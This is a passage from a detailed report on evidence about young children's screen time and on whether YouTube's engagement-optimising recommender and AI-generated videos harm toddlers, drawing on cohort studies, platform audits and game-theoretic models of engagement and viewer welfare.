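The raw gap between the lowest and highest fifths was 12 percentage points, or about four words. A link remained after Fish and colleagues controlled for income, education, ethnicity, the caregiver's mental health and how often someone read or sang to the child, but screens probably account for fewer than four words. The raw gap was 15 points between the richest and poorest fifths, and 30 points between the children with the most and the fewest learning activities at home.

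### Attention and behavior

Caregivers in the same survey also rated the children's behavior. Fish and colleagues report that 39% of the children with the most screen time scored above a threshold for possible emotional and behavioral problems, compared with 17% of those with the least. A link again remained after adjustment. But the same person estimated the screen time and rated the behavior, and an exhausted parent might give higher figures for both.

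Evidence on attention and executive function is thinner. *Screen Time and Executive Function in Toddlerhood* followed 193 British toddlers from age two to age three. Those who used screens more did no worse on executive function at two but did worse at three. This would fit an effect that builds up slowly, though the sample is small. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group considers the evidence on attention mixed and any harm small. Better data should come from the English cohort, since Fish and colleagues tested the children's inhibition and working memory at age three.

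*Beyond Screen Time*, a 2026 review, found that only four of 27 studies of young children examined social, emotional or behavioral outcomes. One of the four, from Australia, is more informative than most because the researchers accounted for the children's initial social skills. Children who watched more television at two still had weaker social skills at four.

### Restless children are given screens

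Knowing how the children started out matters because restlessness may lead to more screen time, which researchers call reverse causation. Parents have more reason to hand a tablet to a toddler who screams through dinner than to one who sits and eats. If so, screen time and restlessness will be correlated even if screens don't make children restless.

Temperament matters. *The Relationship Between Temperament, Screen Exposure, and Psychological Adjustment in Preschool Children*, a study in Zagreb, reports that disruptive behavior was strongly correlated with impulsivity and only weakly with weekend screen time. *Early childhood screen time as a predictor of emotional and behavioral problems*, a study of 2,492 children in China, also suggests some reverse causation. More than two hours of screens a day at age two and a half predicted hyperactivity at four. The same amount at age four was associated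 with hyperactivity, conduct problems, trouble with other children and less helpful behavior. The wider range of problems at four may partly reflect how parents respond to difficult children, since a child's behavior at four can affect screen time at that age but not eighteen months earlier.

Screen use and behaviour problems can each increase the other. The advisory group describes a study in which young children who used tablets more later had more angry outbursts, and children with more outbursts later used tablets more. Sam Wass, a neuroscientist who studies children under five, described similar research at a British parliamentary hearing in January, recorded in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In that research, parents who used a screen to stop a toddler's tantrums tended to see worse tantrums over time.

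Following children for years does not by itself solve the problem. Gath and colleagues did not test language at age two, so children who were slow to talk may already have been watching more. They did measure trouble with other children at both four and a half and eight, so they could compare the same child at the two ages. When a child's screen time rose, so did these problems. This comparison removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as genes or the mother's schooling, but it can't show whether the screen time or the problems changed first.

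### What screens crowd out

Displacement means that screen time replaces time spent on something else. A two-year-old who sleeps for 12 hours has 12 waking hours, and 127 minutes of screen time is about 18% of them. For the fifth of children in England who watch the most, screens take up more than 40%. Talk, play, meals and baths have to fit into the remaining time.

A harmless cartoon can therefore leave a child worse off if it takes up time the child could have spent talking with a parent. If displacement does harm, a recommender system can hurt small children without favoring bad videos, by keeping them watching longer when they could be doing something better.

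How much screen time displaces other activities depends on the activity and the amount of viewing. In *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (2024), Brushe and colleagues followed children from 12 to 36 months of age and measured adults' words, children's vocalizations and conversational turns. The advisory group cites this study for the conclusion that children with more screen time talk less with their parents. In trials, children slept slightly longer when their families reduced screen time. Active play may be less affected. *Screen use, lifestyle habits and mental health in preschool children* reports that preschoolers with more screen time slept less on weekdays, but it reports no independent link between screen time and active play.

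Moderate viewing may displace very little. The Education Policy Institute (EPI, 2026) found that babies with up to two hours of screen time a day had more pretend play, turn-taking and singing than babies with none. Above three hours, according to the advisory group, they had less. Perhaps parents who are home all day with a baby do more of everything, including screens. *Longitudinal associations between screen use and reading in preschool aged children* (2021) also raises the possibility that early reading keeps later screen use down.

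Displacement also does not fully explain the language gap in England. Fish and colleagues controlled for reading, singing, drawing and playing with letters and numbers, and the link between screen time and language remained. But their measure did not cover ordinary conversation, which may be what screens displace most.

### What co-viewing changes

Co-viewing here means watching with a child and talking about what is on the screen. It restores some of the conversation lost to screen time, but it can't replace lost sleep or exercise. The advisory group found that many reviews linked active co-viewing with better language and thinking skills than solo viewing, though one had more mixed results. The group concluded that the harm from long screen time probably comes mostly from children watching alone. Selover, Leggett-James and colleagues (2026), in *Solitary Screen Time Exacerbates Later Socioemotional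 Problems in Young Children*, reached a similar conclusion about children who already had difficulty with spoken language.

The English survey is the main counterexample. Fish and colleagues tested whether the link between viewing and vocabulary was weaker when caregivers often watched with the child, and found no evidence that it was. But they asked only how often the caregiver watched alongside, not whether anyone spoke, so a parent answering email on the sofa could count as co-viewing. Gemma Taylor, a developmental psychologist, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that sitting there passively isn't enough, and that a very fast program leaves the adult no pause to talk.

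Parents who have time to watch a cartoon with their children and talk about it may also help them in other ways, so part of the apparent benefit of co-viewing probably comes from that other help. The advice is still sensible, because talking with a small child is good for the child with or without a screen.

### How the advisory group reached its advice

The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group had less than eleven weeks, from 12 January to 27 March 2026. It searched one database, PubMed, for systematic reviews published since 2010 and found 48. Panel members and a public call for evidence supplied another 15. The group also considered individual studies, interviewed families and consulted charities and academics. It did not formally assess the quality of the research, but noted that most of the studies were cross-sectional.

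Where evidence was lacking, the group applied the precautionary principle, which supports acting when scientists are unsure how large a risk is but there is good reason to expect, and some evidence, that a reasonable measure would reduce it. The group required its measures to be proportionate and unlikely to do harm, and said its advice would need review if the evidence became more certain.

For children under two, it advised avoiding screens except for shared activities such as video calls with relatives. For ages two to five, it advised no more than an hour a day, ideally in sessions of 30 minutes or less, away from meals and bedtime and with little solo viewing. It also told parents to avoid fast-paced content and short-form video, and to choose slow, repetitive and predictable programs.

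The group acknowledges that it found no convincing evidence for any particular limit, and describes its time recommendations as "not based directly on evidence". However, it reads more into two studies than they can support. It cites Gath and colleagues as evidence that problems increase above 1.5 hours a day at age two, but they describe the relationship as linear, with children doing better the less they watched. The 1.5-hour figure is where children's predicted scores crossed the average. The average two-year-old in the study used screens for 1.35 hours a day, not counting background television, so a straight line would cross the average near 1.5 hours even if nothing changed there.

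The other study is the English survey, which the group cites for a threshold of 86 minutes. That figure is the average for the second fifth of children, and Fish and colleagues caution that they did not design their analysis to find thresholds. Their results do suggest that cutting from an hour and a half to 45 minutes makes little difference to vocabulary.

A limit of an hour a day is therefore a cautious round number. It is a reasonable precaution because most families can keep to it easily and it leaves plenty of time for everything else. It may be much harder for a single parent with no childcare, and the group accepts that short periods of passive viewing are unlikely to do harm.

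### The dispute over pace

The advice to avoid fast-paced video is harder to reconcile with Hinten and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found a short-term effect of fantasy but no significant overall effect of pace. The advisory group's bibliography does not include that meta-analysis or any of the experiments on pace and fantasy described earlier. Some of the 63 reviews may draw on these studies, but the group does not discuss them, and its advice on content does not mention fantastical events.

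The sources it does cite are less direct. It cites a meta-analysis on screen time and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for the statement that young brains learn best from slow, predictable content. Its source for the kind of program that suits young children is a book on attention for early-years teachers, which Wass co-wrote. The group acknowledges that the evidence of harm to attention is mixed, yet it proposes telling parents that fast-paced content "can have an adverse effect" on emotional development and self-regulation.

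Wass gave the Culture, Media and Sport Committee a more detailed case against fast content. He argued that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and that young children do this slowly because they know so little. When sights and sounds arrive faster than a child can predict them, the body goes on high alert, so the heart speeds up and energy goes to the muscles. This stress begins while the screen is on, he said, although parents see the bad temper when it goes off. Wass suggested that repeated episodes may contribute to later trouble with emotions, and even to depression and anxiety.

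Wass said there was good evidence that fast content puts children into this state, but did not name a study. He called the evidence for long-term harm more indirect. It consists of links between early screen use and later problems, and one of his examples was the survey by Fish and colleagues, which had come out the day before. They measured how long children used screens, not how fast the content was, and their findings on behavior came from a single survey at age two. The idea that a racing heart leads to a lasting disorder is a hypothesis.

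The null result on pace does not refute his theory, since a child could be stressed and still sort cards well. The theory may also fit the findings on fantasy better than those on pace, because a fantastical event, such as a desk falling through the floor, is highly unpredictable even in a slowly cut scene.

Amy Orben, a psychologist who leads a research team on digital media and mental health, gave the same committee a more skeptical view. In a review of 88 studies covering children up to 18, more time watching video was associated with slightly worse learning and mental health. Orben also described an American modeling study in which an extra hour of video lowered social and emotional skills but improved mathematics and other cognitive skills. In Orben's view, children benefit from the same things on and off screens, including varied activities, good interaction and strong bonds with caregivers.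 Orben said "Screens are not special" but added that companies do engineer them in certain ways.

Wass replied that screens differ from the rest of life because they can supply constant movement, which holds a child's gaze even when the child understands nothing. Orben put more weight on the activities that viewing displaces, without disputing that content matters. Orben also sat on the advisory group, which explains the harm from screens mainly by displacement.

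Slower programs are easier to follow and leave room for a parent to talk, which are reasons to prefer them even if fast cutting does no lasting damage. The group also defines fast pace much more broadly than most experimenters did, to include rapid speech, dense music, bright colors and crowds of characters. A null result for editing speed does not show that all of these are harmless, or that an endless series of 20-second clips is. But a slow cartoon full of impossible events, such as *Little Einsteins*, would pass the group's test for pace despite its effect in the experiments.

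### How large, lasting and certain is the harm?

A reasonable estimate is that the language skills of children who watch screens for five or more hours a day are 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations below those of children who watch for about an hour, after adjusting for other measured differences. A gap of that size would put a typical heavy viewer between the 34th and 42nd percentile of light viewers. Screens probably cause only part of the gap, because no study has measured everything that differs between the families. Any effect of watching for two hours rather than one is likely to be too small for a parent to notice. Some children may be harmed more than the average suggests, most likely those who mostly watch alone or already struggle with language.

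Some of the links last for years. In New Zealand, children who had more screen time at age two still had more trouble getting along with other children at eight. But no one has shown that the brief effects of single cartoons add up to a lasting deficit.

Several hours a day of mostly solitary viewing probably does some harm, mainly by displacing other activities. There is little evidence that an hour or less a day harms children aged two or over, and fast-paced content has not been shown to cause lasting damage. Much remains uncertain because, according to the advisory group, no research on reducing young children's screen time has examined whether their development improves.

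## Do recommendation systems favor harmful videos for young children?

A recommender that prolongs viewing can do harm even if every video is harmless. To blame it for the content too, researchers would have to show that it gives young children more harmful videos than some other way of choosing videos would. They know a fair amount about what toddlers watch and how video makers compete for attention, but they have hardly begun to make that comparison.

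### What YouTube says it optimizes

YouTube's recommendation system is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. YouTube measures satisfaction partly with the viewer surveys described earlier. Arab News reported on an update to the recommender that used survey answers to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

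Click-through rate and watch time remain important signals in YouTube's recommendations, according to Search Engine Journal. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Outsiders can't settle the argument because YouTube has not published how much weight it gives each signal.

YouTube's *Guide to Quality Principles* lists six kinds of low-quality "made for kids" video: those that are heavily commercial, encourage bad behavior, only pretend to be educational, are hard to understand, are sensational or misleading, or use familiar children's characters in strange ways. According to YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content*, the recommender promotes high-quality children's videos, and the principles also guide which videos get into the YouTube Kids app. In 2021 YouTube extended the principles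 to advertising income, so a channel with mostly low-quality children's videos can lose money. When YouTube published the guide, the trade magazine *The Toy Book* reported that machine-learning software decides which videos are high or low quality.

These principles depart from engagement because adults wrote them with children's interests in mind. The sensational category includes bizarre content that may confuse a young audience, which is closer to the experimental findings on fantastical events than the British advisory group's warning about fast pace is. But outsiders cannot easily check how accurately the software applies the principles, or how far a low rating moves a video down the list. The company uses the principles to decide which videos to admit to YouTube Kids, but it has said much less about how the app then ranks them.

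### What two-year-olds watch

For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026) recruited 361 families with a two-year-old in a midwestern American state. In 258 of them, the child watched YouTube or YouTube Kids at least occasionally. The researchers helped families copy the last ten links from the child's viewing history rather than relying on parents' descriptions of the videos. This produced 1,032 usable videos from 158 children. Nine trained coders watched at least the first ten minutes of each video and scored six features.

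| Feature | What the coders looked for | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious pleasure | Treats, toys, parties, slime and other things a child might wish for | 49% |
| "Bedazzling" | Flashing effects, extra giggles and other decoration that could distract a toddler | 39% |
| Branded content | Named toys, foods, shops or attractions | 16% |
| Educational content | A learning goal, such as colors or sharing | 33% shallow, 17% strong |
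| Positive role modeling | Kindness, safety, healthy habits | 37% brief, 15% strong |
| Negative role modeling | Rude, unsafe or violent behavior | 16% brief, 6% severe |

Most of these videos were mild. Violence was so rare that the researchers stopped coding it separately. The sample included 324 songs and 227 programs made for television or other platforms, such as *Sesame Street*. Woods and colleagues scored each video by adding up its good features and subtracting the bad ones. The average score was 0.03 on a scale from −5 to 4, so the good and bad features nearly canceled out overall.

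Few of the videos taught much. Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* describes an earlier study in which only about 4% of young children's videos had high educational value. The two studies used different coding schemes, so the newer study's higher figure does not show that YouTube has improved. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can YouTube help kids learn?* (2024), researchers at SRI Education found that YouTube's early literacy and math videos use characters and plot less than educational television does.

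More recently uploaded videos had more bedazzling, branding and vicarious pleasure. Woods and colleagues suggest that creators may be competing for attention and views. That is plausible, but the correlations were weak, at most 0.22. Selection could also explain the trend. Toddlers still watch only a few of the thousands of videos uploaded in a year like 2015, and those few may have been unusually good from the start.

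The study's coders did not record fantastical events, and they dropped a code for fast pace because they could not agree on what counted as fast. The study therefore can't show how often toddlers see the kind of video that lowered test scores in the laboratory. A viewing history also mixes videos a parent picked with videos that autoplay started.

Toddlers with weaker executive function did not watch more bedazzling, branded or wish-fulfilling videos. We might expect a correlation if such videos did lasting damage, or if the recommender were especially good at showing them to impulsive toddlers. But executive function is hard to measure at age two, and many of the toddlers did not finish the tasks. Among those who could not complete a single trial of waiting for a snack, 89% were YouTube viewers, compared with 70% of the rest, although the researchers only looked for this difference after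 seeing their main results.

### Following the recommendations

To separate what the site recommends from what families choose, auditors start from a particular search or video and record what the site suggests next. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, did this with searches popular among six- to eleven-year-olds, such as *Minecraft* and *MrBeast*. Using a new laptop with no viewing history, they opened one of the 12 recommended videos at random, saved the next set of recommendations, and repeated this until they had 20 sets for each of 12 searches.

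The researchers coded 2,880 video thumbnails. Loud colors, huge faces or similar devices appeared in 79%, and violence, danger or pranks in 41%. They had expected the recommendations to get worse the further they went, but only the visual loudness increased, and only slightly. They suggest that the first thumbnails may already have been so attention-grabbing that there was little room for an increase.

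Recommendations that start from toddlers' videos seem tamer. Radesky and colleagues cite an audit by Papadamou and colleagues, who started from searches such as *Peppa Pig*, followed the recommendations for ten steps, and seldom reached anything inappropriate. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, says that an audit, possibly the same one, showed that small children are likely to encounter disturbing videos. Both descriptions could be fair, since a small risk in one session becomes a large one over a year of daily viewing. The review's other studies of children's content had mixed results. In one, safe videos rarely led to unsafe ones, but unsafe videos often led to more unsafe videos.

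Those audits all came before the surge in AI-generated video and focused on sexual, violent or frightening material. In early 2026, *New York Times* reporters looked for AI-generated video. The Star's reprint of their article, *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), describes how they watched popular children's channels such as *CoComelon* and *Bluey*, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) in 15-minute sessions, reviewing more than 1,000 videos over several weeks. Another printing, The New York Times' *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, adds that they used a private browser, so the recommendations did not reflect months of one child's viewing.

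In one 15-minute session that followed a *CoComelon* video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the Shorts appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Campaigners have since quoted this figure, including at the panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), as if it described what usually follows preschool shows. The reporters established that YouTube recommends such videos to toddlers, but not how often.

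None of this shows what children would have seen if the system had optimized for a different target. Auditors can, however, compare recommendations for different kinds of users. To test whether YouTube steered children toward Russian-language videos, *Empire Amplifier* (2026) compared recommendations for automated accounts that imitated children in Kyrgyzstan with those for adults. Researchers could use the same method to study video quality. Comparing targets is harder because only the platform can change the target while keeping everything else the same.

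### How video makers respond

A recommender also influences which videos people make. Creators earn more from advertising when more people watch, so they have good reason to find out which videos the system recommends. Radesky and colleagues note that some platforms let a creator publish two thumbnails for the same video and keep the one that gets more engagement. A creator who does this for every video will soon learn that shocked faces get more engagement, even without intending to manipulate anyone.

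Large studios test the videos too. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Moonbug, the company behind *CoComelon*, showed episodes to small children beside a second screen playing dull everyday scenes. An observer recorded each time a child looked at the second screen, so the company knew where an episode lost children's attention.

Testing attention is reasonable because children learn little from a program they ignore, but attention is an ambiguous measure. *Learning with Limited Attention* (Shepherd, 2026) explains that people, even infants, tend to look longer both at things that are useful for learning and at things with "bright and shiny" features such as bold colors. A maker can therefore hold a toddler's gaze with a good story or, for less money, with sparkles.

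Generative AI has made these videos even cheaper to produce. LA School Report describes a channel called Jo Jo Funland that posted more than 10,000 videos in its first seven months, from August 2025, or about 50 a day. *Sesame Street* has published about 3,900 on YouTube in 20 years. A creator posting at Jo Jo Funland's rate doesn't need to know in advance what toddlers like. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report on these videos, describes accounts that keep trying new covers, characters and images and use view counts to select the ones that do best. Jenny Radesky, the pediatrician who led the thumbnail study, told the Brookings panel about online tutorials that advise people to make children's videos in bulk until one trends.

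The results often look like the fantastical cartoons in the experiments, but stranger. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" that the *Times* reporters found, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Radesky told them that such videos could, at worst, overload a child's mind. That prediction is reasonable given the research on fantasy, but nobody yet knows whether a few seconds of such a video has the same effect as eleven minutes of *SpongeBob*.

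No one has a good estimate of how many AI-generated videos small children watch. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, found that only three of 100 TikTok videos with the hashtag #cartoonkids were made by humans, according to The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026). But videos under a hashtag reflect what people upload, which may differ greatly from what children see. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube for experts to rate. The videos were chosen for their AI labels and child-related tags, so the collection can help people train and test filters but can't show how common such videos are.

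In January 2026, YouTube removed some of the largest producers, terminating 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). It is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop (mass-produced, low-quality AI video) on a five-point scale. Like the star ratings, this survey relies on adults to answer when the viewer is a toddler. Human creators who never appear on camera complain that the crackdown penalizes them too.

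In April, about 200 organizations and experts signed an open letter asking the heads of YouTube and Google to stop recommending low-quality AI-generated videos to children, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026). The children's advocacy group Fairplay organized the letter.

### When competition leaves viewers with nothing

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to predict the outcome of this competition. In its model, two or more creators each make one video, choosing how much quality to put into it and how many "gaming tricks", such as clickbait or cliffhangers, to use. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers benefit from quality and lose from tricks, though some tolerate tricks better than others.

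The platform knows each viewer's tolerance. It rules out any video that would leave that viewer worse off than watching nothing, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. Creators pay to make a video whether or not the platform recommends it, and earn a fixed amount if it does. Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

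A simple example with made-up numbers shows how competition for engagement can leave viewers with no gain. Suppose a video has quality *q* and a level *g* of manipulative tricks. All viewers are alike, tricks cost almost nothing to add, engagement is *q* + *g*, and a viewer gains 1 + *q* − *g* from watching. A creator who makes no effort produces a video worth 1 to the viewer. But a rival can get more engagement by adding tricks, and competition pushes *g* up to about 1, where the viewer gains nothing. Any more tricks would make the video unacceptable to viewers unless the creator also paid for higher quality. Raising *q* to 0.5, for example, makes room for *g* = 1.5. The video is then both better made and more manipulative, but the viewer still gains 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

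Quality and tricks therefore tend to rise together in the model, and Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in Twitter data. The toddlers' videos show a weak version of it too. The newer videos that Woods and colleagues coded had more bedazzling but also scored higher on education and positive role modeling.

If the platform instead chose at random among the acceptable videos, neither tricks nor quality would improve a creator's chances. Creators would put no effort into either, and viewers would gain 1 from each video. Optimizing for engagement can therefore leave viewers worse off than choosing videos at random.

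Random choice loses its advantage if effortless videos are worthless. Suppose the viewer's gain is *q* − *g* − 0.1. Under random choice, creators would provide the minimum acceptable quality, *q* = 0.1, and viewers would gain nothing. Choosing by engagement would also leave viewers with no gain if they were all alike, but some would benefit if their tolerance for tricks varied. A video with quality *q* = 0.5 and tricks *g* = 0.4 gives ordinary viewers 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0, but viewers who mind tricks only half as much gain 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. They get this gain whenever all the creators are trying to keep the less tolerant viewers. Viewers then do better on average under engagement than under random choice, because engagement gives creators a reason to invest in more than the minimum quality.

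Mass production also makes random selection a worse option. In the model, each creator can post only one video. On a real site, a channel that posts 50 videos a day would dominate a random selection, however bad its videos were.

The model assumes that viewers turn down any video that would leave them worse off than not watching, which limits how many tricks creators can use. This assumption is the model's worst fit for toddlers. Adults sometimes watch such videos anyway, as models of impulsive and reflective choice recognize, but a two-year-old cannot even judge whether a video would leave them worse off. Creators could therefore keep adding tricks until the child would be better off with no video.

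A caregiver can set a limit instead. The *Times* reporters spoke to a mother whose two-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts while she made dinner. When she found disturbing videos in the viewing history, she removed the app from the iPad. The model relies on this kind of refusal, but hers came late and depended on the videos being bad enough to alarm her. A parent is much less likely to delete an app because its videos are merely empty.

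Immorlica and colleagues also find that a platform that ranks purely by quality can get more engagement than one that pursues engagement directly, because creators spend their money on better videos. But they call this an idealized case, since a platform can't always observe quality. YouTube's quality principles for children's video are an attempt to identify it. Creators will compete on quality if the software recognizes it well, but they will supply the alphabet and cheerful colors if that is mostly what the software recognizes.

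### The case for the recommender

Parents usually choose the app, and often the first video. Most of what toddlers watched in Woods and colleagues' study was harmless, and 74% of it carried the "made for kids" label. Radesky and colleagues think the low rate of inappropriate recommendations after toddler searches may mean that platforms have successfully filtered videos for the youngest viewers. YouTube says in *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive* that its principles have moved creators toward better stories and behavior, and that some have replaced junk food in their videos with healthy food.

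Flashy children's entertainment is also older than recommendation systems, and *Tom and Jerry* found an audience without watch-time data. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI-animated children's videos full-time, told the *Times* that television channels rely heavily on visual effects too.

These points make it unlikely that YouTube shows most toddlers a stream of frightening videos, but they are less convincing about videos that are merely bad. Parents are far more likely to choose an app than each video in it, and many parents in the study did not know that YouTube Kids existed. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but not animated AI content, so parents have to spot animated AI content themselves.

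YouTube's enforcement also has gaps. When the reporters sent it five AI channels as examples, it cut all five off from advertising income and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three hyperrealistic AI videos from the app that the reporters had flagged. YouTube evidently had rules that covered these channels and videos, but it acted only after the reporters contacted it.

Engagement optimization probably favors attention-grabbing videos over calmer ones for young children, because creators have strong incentives to make them and toddlers have little ability to resist them. Whether it favors harmful videos, and by how much, is still unknown. No one appears to have tested this directly by giving some families with children under five a recommender trained on engagement and others one trained on a different target, then measuring the children's sleep, language and attention.

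## When does more watching leave the viewer worse off?

Adults often keep watching when they would be better off stopping, although Immorlica and colleagues' model assumes they don't. They open an app for five minutes, enjoy the five minutes, and are still there an hour later. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of chips, modeled how this happens in a paper first posted in 2022 and published in *Management Science* in 2023.

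The platform in their model is not greedy. It wants its users to be happy, but judges this only by how long they stay.

### Session length and net utility

A viewer watches items one after another, controlled by an impulsive System 1 that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective System 2 that considers how the rest of the session is likely to go. The model has four parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning |
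|---|---|
| *v* | Average value of an item to System 2, while it still wants to watch |
| *W* | Value of what the viewer could do instead in the same time, such as sleep |
| *q* | Probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more (the content's "span") |
| *p* | Probability that an item appeals to System 1, so that the viewer goes straight on to the next one (its "moreishness") |

The session has two phases. In the first, System 2 still wants more. The viewer always watches the first item, reaches a second in this phase with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). The viewer gains *v* and loses *W* on each item, so the phase is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

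The second phase starts when System 2 has had enough. The viewer would now like to stop, but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. If the last item of the first phase already fails to appeal, the viewer leaves at once and the second phase has no items. Otherwise the viewer watches one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, for an expected *p*/(1 − *p*) items. These bring nothing and cost *W* each. Adding the two phases gives:

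Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W*·*p*/(1 − *p*)

Both match the paper's expressions. Kleinberg and colleagues number the items from zero, but this doesn't change the count, because item zero is the first item of the first phase. One sentence in the paper gives the probability of being done after each item as *q*, which must be a slip, since the formulas work only if it is 1 − *q*.

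System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the net utility would be negative, the viewer stays away, and both session length and utility are zero. A viewer who was right to start is also right to continue for as long as System 2 wants more, because the expected net utility of continuing is then the same as it was at the start.

If *p* is zero, there is no second phase, and any viewer who gains from each item benefits from longer sessions, as engagement optimization assumes.

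### A worked example

Suppose *q* = 0.8, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. The viewer wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in all.

With *p* = 0.2, the viewer watches an average of 0.25 unwanted items, so the session lasts 5.25 items and the net utility is 2.25. With *p* = 0.7, the average rises to 2.33 unwanted items. The session is then 40% longer, at 7.33 items, but the net utility falls to 0.17. With *p* = 0.8, the session would last nine items and the net utility would be −1.5, so an adult with foresight would not start watching.

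The turning point is at *p* = 5/7, or about 0.71, where the session lasts 7.5 items and the viewer gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that makes sessions longest leaves the viewer no better off than doing something else. If a company experimented with ever more moreish videos, sessions would lengthen steadily until its users quit "cold turkey".

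### The content manifold

A platform chooses videos by features it can observe, such as topic, length and style. Each selection produces some combination of *p*, *q* and *v*, which the platform can't set directly. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations available to a platform its content manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape such as a curve or surface, and a platform moves around on its manifold when it changes what it recommends.

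Whether higher engagement helps the viewer depends on the direction of the move. The table shows three moves from the same starting point, with *W* still at 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | *v* | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Better videos | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 6.92 | 3.75 |
| More moreish videos | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
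| Padded videos | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10.25 | 1.75 |

Sessions get longer in all three cases, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. In this example it would choose the padded videos, which produce the longest sessions.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that optimizing for engagement can lead a platform away from the best content only if the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Similarly, an hour-long counting video that teaches a preschooler no more than a three-minute song would waste the child's time even without frantic editing.

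Catchy videos can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose *v* starts at 1.5 and rises by as much as *p* does. Utility then increases until *p* is about 0.55, where the session lasts 6.2 items and the viewer gains 4.0. Beyond that point utility falls, but sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.87, where they last 11.9 items and the viewer gains nothing. A recommender that follows engagement therefore helps the viewer at first, but then raises *p* well past the level that is best for them.

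Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for the most a viewer can lose under these conditions. If *p* never exceeds 0.05, *v* stays within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best available session lasts about five items, the viewer loses at most 0.28 out of roughly 2.5 when content is chosen by engagement. Children's video is unlikely to meet these conditions, since the toddlers' videos that Woods and colleagues coded varied widely in educational value.

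### Can a platform raise utility cheaply?

A platform might have to give up very little engagement to make its users much better off. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes models a platform that shows two items at a time. Everyone quite likes the popular items. Most people dislike the niche items, but a few love them. If these people are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing only popular items, and never finds out who they are. It could instead show everyone one item of each type at first, and keep doing so only for people whose choices suggest they love the niche.

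How much engagement the platform loses under this alternative depends on how much it cares about the future. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, engagement falls by 1.2% and average utility rises by 51.1%. At 99%, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%. If the platform cares only about the present, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

The average gain is shared unevenly. In these calculations, the extremely rare users who love the niche benefit enormously, while everyone else loses a little during the trial. The model also assumes that people always choose whatever is best for them, including leaving, and Besbes leaves inconsistent preferences to future work. That assumption can't be relied on for a toddler, so a platform couldn't infer from a toddler's choice between a slow story and a surprise-egg video which was better for the toddler. But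 the model shows that a large difference in utility can accompany a tiny difference in engagement, so a company can't assume that serving its users better will be expensive.

### Taking away the exit

This argument extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model to small children, a case they did not model. In the original, a platform cannot raise *p* without limit, because viewers who expect watching to leave them worse off stay away. A two-year-old cannot judge in advance whether a session will be good for them, so the simplest change is to remove the option of refusing the app and keep everything else the same. For the toddler, *v* and *q* now describe how much good the videos do and for how long, whatever the child thinks of them.

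| *p* | Adult's session | Adult's net utility | Toddler's session | Toddler's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 14 | −6.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 24 | −16.5 |

A platform that maximizes engagement raises *p* only to 0.71 for foresighted adults, but it has no reason to stop raising *p* for toddlers, because every increase makes their sessions longer. Adults at least break even on average. Toddlers' losses have no limit in the model, although hunger, sleep and flat batteries limit them in real life.

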